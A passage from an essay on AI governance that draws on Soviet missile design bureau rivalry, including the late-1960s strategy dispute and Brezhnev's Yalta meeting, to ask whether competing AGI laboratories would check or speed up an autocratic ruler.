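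In the late 1960s the rivalry became part of a dispute about nuclear strategy that participants called the "small civil war". The Soviet Union had built many missiles in silos too weak to survive an attack, so it could use them effectively only by striking first. The military, industrial and political leadership had to decide whether to keep such a force or pay for one that could survive and retaliate. Brezhnev called a meeting near Yalta to settle the matter, and the leadership chose to put missiles with several warheads in stronger silos. It approved three new types, with four, six and eight warheads. Two came from Yangel's design bureau and one from Chelomei's, and Podvig thinks the leadership chose these three largely to satisfy the bureaus and to save money on rebuilding silos.

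So state bodies under one ruler can disagree even about nuclear war. The argument also ended in a safer strategy, although it is hard to tell how much the rivalry between designers contributed. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, favoured missiles that could survive an attack, and Brezhnev relied heavily on his advice. Keldysh didn't run a missile bureau, so the most useful adviser may have been someone who wasn't competing for the contract.

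The rivals argued about how to deter the United States and who should get the work, but none of them questioned the party's right to rule. Their influence depended on the leaders, who sometimes allowed them little on politically important projects. *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* finds that the leadership steadily restricted chief designers' influence over human spaceflight after 1960, and that a handful of top party leaders controlled the programme. According to the officials in Burr and Savranskaya's account, the defence industry gained more power over nuclear forces in the 1970s, when Brezhnev was ill and often inactive, and used it to get more orders.

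This supports the objection that competing laboratories would help the ruler build AGI faster without restraining him. He could play them off against one another, give the best one more chips and use whatever it produced. The objection seems mostly right that they wouldn't restrain him, since any protection they provide by inspecting one another's models goes to him.

Rivalry is less certain to speed up AGI. Competing laboratories try different methods, and their staff work harder when they might lose. But the laboratories also duplicate one another's work and divide scarce chips. If a country had enough chips for one laboratory to train a new model in two months, five laboratories with equal shares would need ten months each. Former Soviet officials complained that the commission in charge of military industry kept obsolete weapons in production and delayed advanced ones. The rivalry between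 bureaus may therefore have produced more missiles rather than better ones. A country short of chips, as China is, might well reach AGI sooner with a single laboratory.

Private ownership could still matter indirectly, by preserving a larger number of laboratories. A ruler can merge two state laboratories by decree, while private owners will try to prevent a merger that would take their companies from them. This protection isn't very strong. Shandong Steel took over its private competitor Rizhao despite the owner's objections, and Forethought expects the rising cost of training to leave fewer leading developers even without government intervention. Laboratories can also survive without private owners, as the Soviet bureaus did for decades. And a ruler who wanted only one laboratory at the frontier could give it all the best chips, without having to close or buy the others.
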